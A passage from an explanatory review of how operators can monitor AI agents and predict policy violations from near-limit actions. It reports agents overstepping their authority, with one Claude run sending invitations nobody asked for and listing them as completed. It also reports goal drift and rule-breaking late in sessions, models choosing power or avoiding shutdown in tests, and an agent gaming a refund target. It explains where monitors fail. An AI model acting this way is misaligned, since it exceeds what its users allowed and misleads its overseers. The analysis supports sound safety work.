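| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from Mild, 96.9% from Elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from every level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from every level |

*SafetyDrift* calls a level a point of no return if the five-step risk is above 85%. Only research and communication tasks have such points, and Mild exceeds the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. The name overstates the evidence, because an agent at Elevated can still stop or be stopped by a person. The 96.9% figure describes what happened when nobody intervened.

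Some of these violations may also be harmless. Research and communication tasks include client correspondence and press releases, which an agent normally has to send to someone. The labels record that the agent read sensitive data and then sent something, but not what it sent. An agent that removed every customer's name before emailing a summary would still count as Violated. The researchers concede that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

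### Testing the monitor on 72 traces

Of the 72 test traces, 38 contained a violation and 34 did not. The researchers compared their monitor with a keyword filter, which flags network tools and any code run on sensitive data, and with Claude Haiku, which judged each action. One version of the judge received only the current action, and another also received the three before it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

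| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Judge, current action only | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Judge, with recent actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

The SafetyDrift monitor warned an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Its large apparent lead over the judge may come partly from its access to the task's category, which alone predicts most of the outcomes.

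A monitor that flagged every data-handling task and every research and communication task, regardless of what the agent did, would perform nearly as well as *SafetyDrift*'s monitor. In the full set of 357 traces, it would catch 180 of the 186 that contained violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%). *SafetyDrift* does not report this comparison, and these figures come from its category table, not from the test traces.

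The match may be even closer on the test traces. The researchers kept the proportions of categories and violations the same when they divided the data, so the test set should contain a fifth of each category. That would be 16 data-handling traces with violations and four without, plus 20 research and communication traces, all with violations. Flagging these 40 traces would catch 36 of the 38 violating traces and wrongly flag four of the 34 safe ones, which is exactly the monitor's score. The researchers do not publish the categories of the 72 test traces, so this is only their expected composition.

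The published risks show why the monitor might behave this way. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 worked well. Every data-handling level is above that range and every technical level is far below it, so the agent's actions within those tasks would not affect whether the monitor flags them. When the researchers gave the monitor the previous risk level as well as the current one, it predicted the next level more accurately, but its detection and false positive rates did not change.

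The average warning of 3.7 steps also doesn't show that the monitor does better than a category rule. If every communication task ends in a violation, a monitor can give a longer warning by flagging the task sooner, and a rule that flags all communication tasks would do so before the first step.

The researchers do not report the monitor's results within each category, which are needed to tell whether it adds anything, and their data could hardly support such a breakdown. Research and communication has no safe traces that the monitor could wrongly flag. The two technical categories have six violations between them, and only one or two of those would be in the test set. Data handling is the only category with a useful mix of safe traces and violations, but its test set probably contains just four safe traces.

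The judge's score is also hard to interpret, because the monitor predicts violations from the same risk levels that define them. If the judge approved an email because its contents were harmless, the researchers would still have counted that as a miss. So the result doesn't show that language models are poor at predicting violations.

More than half of the test traces contained violations. If only 1% of real tasks contained them, more than nine in ten of the monitor's alerts would be false.

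### Acting on a prediction

A category rule is still useful for deciding which tasks need supervision, but the operator then has to supervise every task in the category, including those that would have gone well. A prediction that responds to the agent's behaviour could save some of that work.

*ProbGuard* uses a similar Markov chain for self-driving cars and household robots. For example, if an agent is in the kitchen with the stove off, the model gives a 17% chance that the stove will be on at the next step, because this happened in 31 of 184 recorded transitions. A short record may miss transitions that are rare but possible, so the model gives each of them a small probability instead of zero. *ProbGuard* also tests what happens when the monitor intervenes.

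In the household tests, the monitor prompted the agent again whenever the agent's predicted chance of staying safe fell too low. Unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the agents completed about 80% as many tasks as they did without the monitor. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 94%, but the agents completed even fewer tasks. These results show that intervention can help, but frequent reminders could reduce unsafe behaviour even if the predictions were poor.

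For cars, the longest warning at a threshold that produced no false alarms came 15.8 seconds before a violation. A more cautious threshold gave warnings of up to 38.7 seconds. These are maximums, so a typical warning may be much shorter.

### Harmless and harmful runs of the same task

A better test of prediction compares two runs of the same task, one that ends badly and one that does not. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 such runs, written by GPT-5-mini in matched pairs. In one case, an agent working on university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty. These steps are normal, but they can also set up the admission of candidates whom certain professors have already chosen. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the run ends.

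The benchmark scores monitors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really end badly) with recall (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because half the runs end badly, a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Knowing the task doesn't help predict the ending, since each task appears once with each ending. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, had an F1 of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same as if it had flagged every run.

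Gemma3-27B scored higher, at 0.839, and human annotators averaged 0.907. The researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3, so the human average is somewhat inflated. Three models built to detect unsafe content scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the score for flagging everything. The researchers conclude that training on openly harmful examples does not teach a model to recognise harmless-looking preparation.

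*PreAct-Bench* therefore offers better evidence than *SafetyDrift* that a monitor can predict violations from the steps themselves, but its runs are written descriptions, not logs of working agents. GPT-5-mini knew the hidden aim when it wrote each harmful version, and its first drafts contained giveaway phrases such as "frame as". The researchers replaced these phrases, but subtler differences in wording may remain that an operator's logs would not contain.

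*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) also compares drifting runs with harmless ones, using desktop computing, financial filings and clinical records. The researchers used 80 tasks to build 80 harmless runs, 81 paired versions that drift and 87 runs of another deceptive type. They found that signals from individual steps did not show whether a run still matched the task the user had authorised.

They also report the share of harmless runs in which a monitor never raises an alarm. This is a harder test than a per-step false positive rate because false alarms accumulate over a run, as they do over a long Claude Code session.

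### When a helpful step exceeds the agent's authority

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* examines how often agents take a tempting shortcut when they could finish the task without it. In one task, the agent must create a poll for a meeting, share the link, and close the poll once at least four people have voted, all of which it can do with three tool calls.

The study classifies oversteps by the type of limit the agent exceeds. Looking up the profiles of everyone who voted is data drift. Sending them calendar invitations in the user's name is scope drift, because it affects people outside the request. Scheduling a later reminder is time drift, because it extends a task that should have ended. Using a tool outside the permitted set is tool drift.

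A separate label gives the reason the action is wrong. Collecting the voters' profiles breaks data minimisation, the principle that an agent should not collect more than it needs. Looking through the user's earlier polls breaks purpose limitation, because the user did not provide those records for this task. The unrequested invitations cross an implicit red line, and the fourth label is for explicit prohibitions.

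In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed the poll correctly, then sent the invitations and saved a summary. The polling software had returned one field that recommended an invitation and another that marked the summary as unsaved. The agent listed both actions as completed and offered to post the result to Slack. It apparently treated the software's suggestions as part of its task.

Each of these extra actions counts as a violation by itself. The study shows that a step can look helpful in context and still exceed the agent's authority. Unlike *SafetyDrift*, it does not test whether individually permitted steps can add up to a violation.

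### How the researchers built and labelled the tasks

Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed the 648 tasks and marked 3,911 drift points, which are specific tool calls that would exceed the agent's authority. A fixed rule then compared each agent's calls with this list, so it would miss any overstep that Sonnet had not marked.

The researchers wanted tasks that would tempt an agent to drift without forcing it to. They had two other models attempt each task four times each, and accepted the task automatically only if at least two of the eight runs drifted and at least one made all the necessary calls. If a task failed this check, Claude revised it, with instructions to strengthen hints that the models had ignored. On average, about one run in eight drifted on the first version, and about two in eight after one revision. Almost half the tasks never passed the automatic check and went to human review.

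The reported rates therefore come from tasks that the researchers selected and rewrote to produce drift. They call the benchmark a stress test and do not claim to measure how common drift is in ordinary use. A human annotator checked 20 of the finished tasks and found the permitted route sound in only 14.

### Which agents drifted

The researchers tested 13 models from five families: Claude, Qwen, Mistral, MiniMax and Llama. These seven show the range.

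| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift | Runs completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

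Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift rate doesn't show that it resists drift, because it seldom finished the work. Ministral-3-14B did best at finishing tasks without drifting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest drift rate, but the researchers also used it as one of two models to select tasks, so the benchmark may contain more of the temptations that make it drift.

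Agents could finish most tasks without drifting. Eight of the models together attempted each task up to 32 times, and at least one attempt succeeded without drift on 86% of tasks. Only 35 of 644 tasks were completed solely in attempts that contained drift. Within a model family and subject area, successful runs were barely more likely to contain drift than unsuccessful ones, so the link between ability and drift comes mainly from differences between families.

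Data drift usually occurred in the first half of a run and the other types came later, but data drift only weakly predicted the others, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.15. The task was a better predictor. For the three models that drifted most, a task that caused drift at least once in four attempts did so in about 85% of attempts on average. As with *SafetyDrift*, an operator might learn more from knowing an agent's task than from watching its first few steps.

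Making agents plan before acting reduced drift in three of the four models tested this way, but it made them less useful. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, and its completion rate fell from 93% to 24%.

### Goal drift in long runs

Earlier experiments tested whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then gave it emails and news stories that argued for the opposite goal. The drift score was how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its instructions. An agent that invested 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

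Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply told the agent to maximise profit. They fell sharply when the instructions said profit was the only goal and told the agent to ignore emissions completely. Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64.

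Agents may drift because they copy what they have already done. The researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most drift scores fell. When they instead filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, the scores rose as the number of examples grew. Most of the correlations in this second experiment were not statistically significant, so they regard it as only suggestive.

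Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift. But when these models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. Handing a half-finished task from one agent to another could therefore pass on the drift.

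Some of this inherited drift was a failure to undo earlier decisions. After a long period of investing for low emissions, agents put new money into profitable shares, as instructed, but kept the shares they had bought earlier. Checking only their latest purchases would have revealed nothing wrong, even though the portfolio as a whole did not match the goal.

Coding agents can also become less obedient as a session continues. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, but the code contained comments in favor of keeping it. A language-model judge found no deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini at the first request, but by the ninth it found one in every run. The other two models rarely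 broke this rule. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end are unlikely to explain the rise.

GPT-5 mini broke its instructions by writing more secure code, which many reviewers would approve if they did not know the rule. The agents were generally much less willing to break rules that favoured security or privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 did give up privacy under pressure. The study used ten runs per experiment and deliberately persuasive comments, so it shows that compliance can decline but not how often this happens in real work.

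In a simple Markov chain, the chance of a violation from a given level is the same however long the agent has been running. These results show that, for GPT-5 mini, such a model would overstate the risk at the first request and understate it at the ninth. An operator could fit separate chains for the early, middle and late parts of a run, but would then have to estimate three times as many probabilities from the same traces.

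## Whether near misses predict violations

*SafetyDrift* trained its Markov chain on runs that contained violations. An operator whose agents have committed no violations may hope to use near-limit actions instead, but this works only if near-limit actions and violations tend to rise and fall together. Nobody appears to have tested this across a large population of deployed agents, but researchers in road safety, aviation and mining have checked similar assumptions against real accidents.

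### Near-crashes and crashes on the road

Engineers may wait years for enough crashes to tell whether a junction on a quiet road is dangerous. Many therefore count traffic conflicts, in which road users come close to colliding. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Like a margin, it reaches zero when the vehicles collide.

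*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car Study, which recorded ordinary driving with video and motion sensors. It compared 68 crashes with 760 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve about as hard as the vehicle allowed. A driver's expected number of crashes was 23% higher for each additional near-crash. The two counts also varied together across types of weather, lighting and road surface, with R-squared values of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be an exact straight-line relationship). Such high values are easier to get than they seem, because each test compares only a few categories, and the conditions in which people drive most will usually have the most crashes and the most near-crashes.

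The number of near-crashes per crash varied with traffic density, road surface and road shape. This matters when researchers pool the two to estimate how much a factor raises the risk of a crash. The pooled estimates were more precise than estimates from crashes alone, but always lower. An operator who used near-limit actions to find out which tools or instructions lead to violations could likewise underestimate how much the worst ones raise the risk.

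Some crashes also had different causes from the near-crashes. When the danger was a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only five of 14 crashes. Part of this gap comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action, so near-crashes mostly involve people who noticed the danger in time. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two statistical methods to the same study and found that rear-striking near-crashes were a severely distorted sample. Guo and his co-authors are less worried, because they treat the driver's reaction as part of the outcome rather than as a risk factor.

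An agent could show the same pattern. It may often refund $499 because it is applying the $500 limit correctly, then refund $900 because it has lost track of the rule during a long conversation. Counting the $499 refunds would not help predict the $900 one.

Data from cars now provide much larger samples. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with police-reported crashes on roads in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches of road with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. At one merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles braked hard more than 70 times as often as on an average California freeway, and there were more than 80 crashes in ten years. Traffic there crosses at high speed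 within about 100 metres, which plausibly causes both the hard braking and the crashes.

The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses the logarithm of the braking rate, as its results table indicates, doubling that rate is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. An operator should therefore not use a rate for converting near misses into violations that was measured on someone else's agents.

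The study also compares different roads rather than the same roads over time. The braking data come from September 2025 and the crash data from the previous decade. The results show that dangerous roads have more hard braking, but not that a road becomes more dangerous when hard braking increases. An operator who treats an agent's rising near-limit rate as a warning is assuming the equivalent of the second claim.

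The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also depends on how a near-crash is defined. The 100-Car Study recorded about 11 near-crashes for each crash. A later and much larger American study recorded fewer than four, according to the counts in *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020). In *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020), 30 days of driving produced 3,374 near-crashes and one crash. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers who apply different thresholds to the same driving data get different numbers of near-crashes. The more recent *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes as surrogates specifically for events of high and moderate severity.

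### Incidents and flight data in aviation

Among major American airlines between 1990 and early 1996, those with more incidents did not have a higher death risk. Barnett and Wang, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), measured death risk as the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random dies on it. This risk had a correlation of −0.10 with the rate of incidents and −0.34 with the rate of serious non-fatal accidents. Barnett had already remarked in *Up Where We Belong?* (1997) that non-fatal events become a worse indicator of death risk as minor ones are excluded, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

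These correlations are weak evidence of a negative link. Even with 20 airlines, chance would often produce a correlation of −0.34. Only 15 accidents killed passengers on the largest domestic airlines in ten years, and Barnett and Wang calculate that the differences in death risk between those airlines could be due to chance. If the airlines were equally safe, no indicator could predict which was more dangerous. The result is a good reason not to rank airlines by their incidents, but it doesn't show that incidents and fatal crashes have unrelated causes.

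The trend over time is harder to dismiss. Barnett and Wang note that major American airlines reported incidents and accidents twice as often per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two thirds. More thorough reporting may explain some of the increase, just as a stricter classifier denies the same agent more often.

People also respond to near misses, which can weaken the link between near misses and accidents. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved their procedures after accidents, but after near misses only if the danger was obvious. If airlines fix the causes of alarming near misses, fewer accidents will follow them than their severity suggests. An operator who corrects an agent after each near-limit action should likewise expect fewer violations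 than those actions suggest.

Flight recorders avoid the reporting problem because they measure every landing. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project* (2012) used data from 837 Airbus A320 flights to develop warning signs of a runway overrun, in which a landing aircraft runs off the end. The signs include how far along the runway the aircraft touches down, how its speed compares with the target, and the height at which its approach first becomes stable. A stable approach requires, among other things, a descent no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. The software's settings affected the results so much that the team had to change the program and adjust several constants.

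The trial tested whether the measurements were reliable, but it could not test whether they predict overruns, because overruns are far too rare to study in 837 flights. The choice of measurements is based on what investigators know about past accidents. EOFDM (2017), a European working group on flight data, likewise lists the precursors of several types of runway accident and derives measurements from the list. An operator of AI agents could derive measurements in the same way from known violations by its own agents or other people's.

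Conditions can also change the risk at a given margin. The Flight Safety Foundation found that tailwinds and wet runways were common in landing accidents of this kind. A touchdown point that leaves plenty of room on a dry runway may leave too little on a wet one.

### Heinrich's ratio

The belief that near misses predict serious accidents comes largely from the work of Herbert Heinrich, an American safety specialist. In the 1930s, after studying about 50,000 workplace incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, and many infer that reducing the incidents at the bottom will proportionally reduce the major injuries at the top.

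Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, argues that many deaths and severe injuries happen without any lesser incident beforehand. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that he also objected that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, using data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Each additional event raised the odds of a death the following year by 8% (odds ratio 1.08).

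| Event in the earlier year | Odds ratio by itself | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Controlling for hours worked and the other types of event removed most of the apparent effect. A large mine has more incidents and more deaths than a small one because more people work there. Likewise, an agent that handles more refunds will have more near-limit refunds and more violations, even if no single refund is riskier.

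The remaining 2% may also reflect the type of mine, which the model does not include. Almost half the mines were sand and gravel operations. An underground coal mine has dangers that a gravel pit does not, such as roof falls.

The counts did not form Heinrich's triangle either. The mines reported 22,140 events without injury and 99,643 injuries that led to lost or restricted days. Mines only have to report certain events without injury, such as explosions, roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. A broader reporting rule would have raised the count of events without injury.

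An operator with many agents could copy this design. For each agent and month, the operator would record the number of near-limit actions, the total number of actions and the type of task, then check for violations in the following month. The near-limit count is a useful warning only if adding it improves on a prediction made from the total number of actions and the type of task. If violations are too rare, the operator could instead predict denied attempts to break the limit, counting only those a person has confirmed were correctly denied.

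### Extrapolating from near misses to breaches

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. It provides a way to estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened, if the sample contains enough milder events of the same kind. Under fairly general conditions, the values above a high threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like.

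*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this to time to collision. The researchers reverse its sign, so that more dangerous conflicts have higher values and a crash corresponds to zero or above. They fit the distribution to the conflicts, without using crash records, and calculate the probability that a value reaches zero.

For an agent, let x be the size of an action divided by the limit, so that a $450 refund under a $500 limit has an x of 0.90. A breach here means any attempt with x above 1, whether or not something blocks it. The simplest version of the distribution is exponential, which means that the number of actions falls by the same proportion over each equal step towards the limit. If u is the threshold and s is the mean excess (the average distance above u among actions that exceed it), then

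P(x > 1) = P(x > u) × e^(−(1 − u)/s)

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions have an x above 0.9, and those actions exceed 0.9 by 0.02 on average. The breach probability is 0.02 × e^(−5), or about 0.013%. For a second agent with the same near-limit rate but a mean excess of 0.03, the probability is 0.02 × e^(−3.33), or about 0.07%. An operator who records only the near-limit rate would miss that the second agent is about five times as likely to breach the limit.

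The full distribution has a shape parameter, ξ, and a scale parameter, σ:

P(x > 1) = P(x > u) × (1 + ξ(1 − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

A positive ξ gives a heavier tail than the exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum value. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ). In the table, the near-limit rate stays at 2% and the mean excess at 0.02, and only the shape changes.

| Shape ξ | Tail | Breaches per million actions |
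|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Stops at x = 1.02 | 3 |
| 0 | Exponential | 135 |
| 0.2 | Heavier than exponential | 347 |

With only 50 near-limit actions, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so an operator usually couldn't tell which row applied. A simple check is to recalculate the mean excess at higher thresholds, such as 0.92 and 0.94. The mean excess should stay the same if the tail is exponential, rise if the tail is heavier and fall if the tail ends at a finite value.

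Errors in the data matter more here than in an ordinary average. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 refunds, 200 of them with x above 0.9 and a mean excess of 0.02. If the log records a $15.00 refund as $1,500, which gives x = 3, this one mistake raises the mean excess to 0.03 and the estimated breach probability from 0.013% to 0.07%. The Flight Safety Foundation relays a similar warning from the Civil Aviation Authority that extreme outliers in flight data are suspect and that analysts must validate each significant event.

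The method also assumes that a breach is a more extreme version of a near miss. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly treats collisions as the most extreme conflicts, but distinguishes the probability of a conflict from that of a collision. The assumption that breaches are extreme near misses fails for the agent that refunds $900 because it has lost the rule.

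### What zero violations can rule out

An operator who has seen no violations can still put an upper limit on their rate. If each action has a probability p of being a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 10,000 actions without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%.

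The bound assumes that the operator would have noticed every violation. If the operator misses 17% of them, the bound rises to about 3.6/n. It is also too low if violations cluster, because 10,000 actions in a few long sessions provide less independent evidence than 10,000 separate ones.

Operators can use the rule to check the tail estimates. For a mean excess of 0.02, the exponential model predicts 1.3 breaches in 10,000 actions, and an agent would have none about a quarter of the time. For a mean excess of 0.03, it predicts seven breaches, and the chance of none is less than one in a thousand. An operator who measured 0.03 and found no attempts above the limit should conclude that the model is wrong for this agent.

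Measuring the violation rate directly is slow when violations are rare. The operator would need about 22,000 actions without a violation to conclude that the rate is below 0.013%, and three million to conclude that it is below one in a million. Extrapolation can give an estimate much sooner, but it depends on the shape of the tail.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it normally refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the elicitation probability. It serves as a margin because it distinguishes questions the model nearly always refuses from those it often doesn't.

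One study used a version of Claude to write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of its experiments calculated the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. The study then used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a question draws out the harmful output) among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

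The forecast converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The researchers take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer questions. Suppose the top question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.005% and the top question in 1,000 has 0.7%. Between the two, −log p halves, from about 10 to about 5. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the top question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 8%, and the top question in 100,000 about 29%.

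The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

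The tail method was clearly better, but its errors were still large, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A reported 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors concern probabilities very close to zero, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method forecast too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

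The researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether it would exceed one half. In another experiment, they varied the model's standing instructions and forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

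The researchers made and tested the forecast using questions from the same source. They did not test what happens when users change their questions, as people trying to get round a model's refusals will. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the evaluation, well short of the billions a popular model receives. No one appears to have replicated the work independently.

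Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use as a measure of how close a model is to a given behaviour, but did not try it. For an agent, an operator could replay a $620 claim 100 times in a test environment and count how often the agent attempts to pay it in full. This measures attempted breaches directly, whereas a $490 refund only resembles a breach in size. Replaying claims takes far more computation than reading a log, so an operator might reserve it for the cases that look most dangerous.

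### Bunching, blocks and targets

Extrapolation fails when actions bunch just below a limit. In a month of 10,000 refunds, the shop that sells a phone for $489 made 120 refunds above $475, and 110 of them were for the phone. With u at 0.95, the mean excess is about 0.028, and the exponential formula predicts 20 refunds above $500. But no phone refund can exceed the phone's price, so the prediction is wrong however large the sample. If the price rises to $509, all 110 phone refunds will need a manager's approval, and the formula does not predict this either. The operator should exclude phone refunds before fitting the tail.

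An agent that knows the limit can also cause bunching. If it settles claims of $620 for $499, its refunds will pile up just below x = 1, with few or none above. The pile shows how often the limit changed what the agent did. The operator can use the sizes of the claims to estimate what would happen without the limit.

A hard block, such as payment software that rejects every refund above $500, cuts off the tail of the distribution of completed refunds. If an operator fits a distribution only to those refunds, the estimated tail will tend to stop at the limit, giving a breach probability of zero. That is correct while the block works, but the operator also wants to know how often the agent would exceed the limit if the block failed. The operator can estimate this from denied attempts, without extrapolating. If 40 of the agent's 10,040 attempted refunds were above $500, about 0.4% of its attempts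 would have been violations without the block. The logs must keep the amount the agent requested, and the operator should count repeated attempts at the same refund once.

Setting a target for the near-limit rate can make the rate useless as a warning. Suppose the shop tells its agent to keep refunds over $475 to less than 0.5% of the total. The agent could comply by paying phone customers $470, which is $19 less than they are owed, or by splitting each refund into two payments of $244.50. The near-limit rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.1%, but a fault that occasionally makes the agent refund $900 would remain. The same thing can happen without instructing the agent, if the team that maintains it is judged on the rate and adjusts the agent's prompts until the rate falls. The operator can detect this by checking whether attempts above $500 also fall and whether customers still receive what they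 are owed.

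## Comparing an agent's behaviour with its own past

An agent can change in many ways without affecting its near-limit rate. The simulated agent in Fernandez's study, for example, moved most of its work to riskier tools without breaking any rule. To look for such changes, operators can choose features of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it calls, and compare them in logs from a baseline period and a recent window. An alarm goes off if the difference exceeds a threshold.

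Operators can detect only the changes that affect the features they measure. For example, if a refund agent makes the same number of payments but pays out more each time, a count of its tool calls will stay the same.

Operators can keep the baseline fixed or update it over time, but updating it can hide slow drift. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds a month, 50 of them near the limit, and the near-limit count grows by 5% every month. An operator who compares each month with the one before sees 50, then about 53, then 55, and chance could explain each step. After a year the count is about 90, clearly different from the original 50.

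A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it goes out of date as the agent's work changes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current practice has no method for setting a new baseline when a system's behaviour has changed but its configuration has not. They also found no accepted criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from a drift in goals.

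### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring drift, the Agent Stability Index. The index is designed for groups of agents that work together, and it combines twelve measures in four categories.

| Group | Weight | What the index tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of answers to equivalent inputs; steps of reasoning; stated confidence against actual accuracy |
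| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call; in what order; with what parameters |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; how far each agent keeps to its own kind of work |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; how often a person has to intervene |

Each measure becomes a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three scores in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds up the results. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

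Because the index is an average, it can hide a severe change in one area. If all three tool scores fell to zero and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but its weight in the index is only 0.067, a third of its group's weight. If that score fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. An operator can avoid this by plotting the twelve scores separately, but this causes more false alarms. If each score has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given window and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11%.

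A baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. If an agent makes one tool call per interaction and uses a particular tool 30% of the time, that tool's share would be 15% or lower, or 45% or higher, in more than one in five such baselines. The agent would then seem to drift when it returned to its usual 30%.

None of the twelve measures counts actions close to a policy limit, so an operator would have to add a measure of how often they occur. Despite its name, the "behavioural boundaries" group does not refer to policy limits.

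### Measuring a change in tool use

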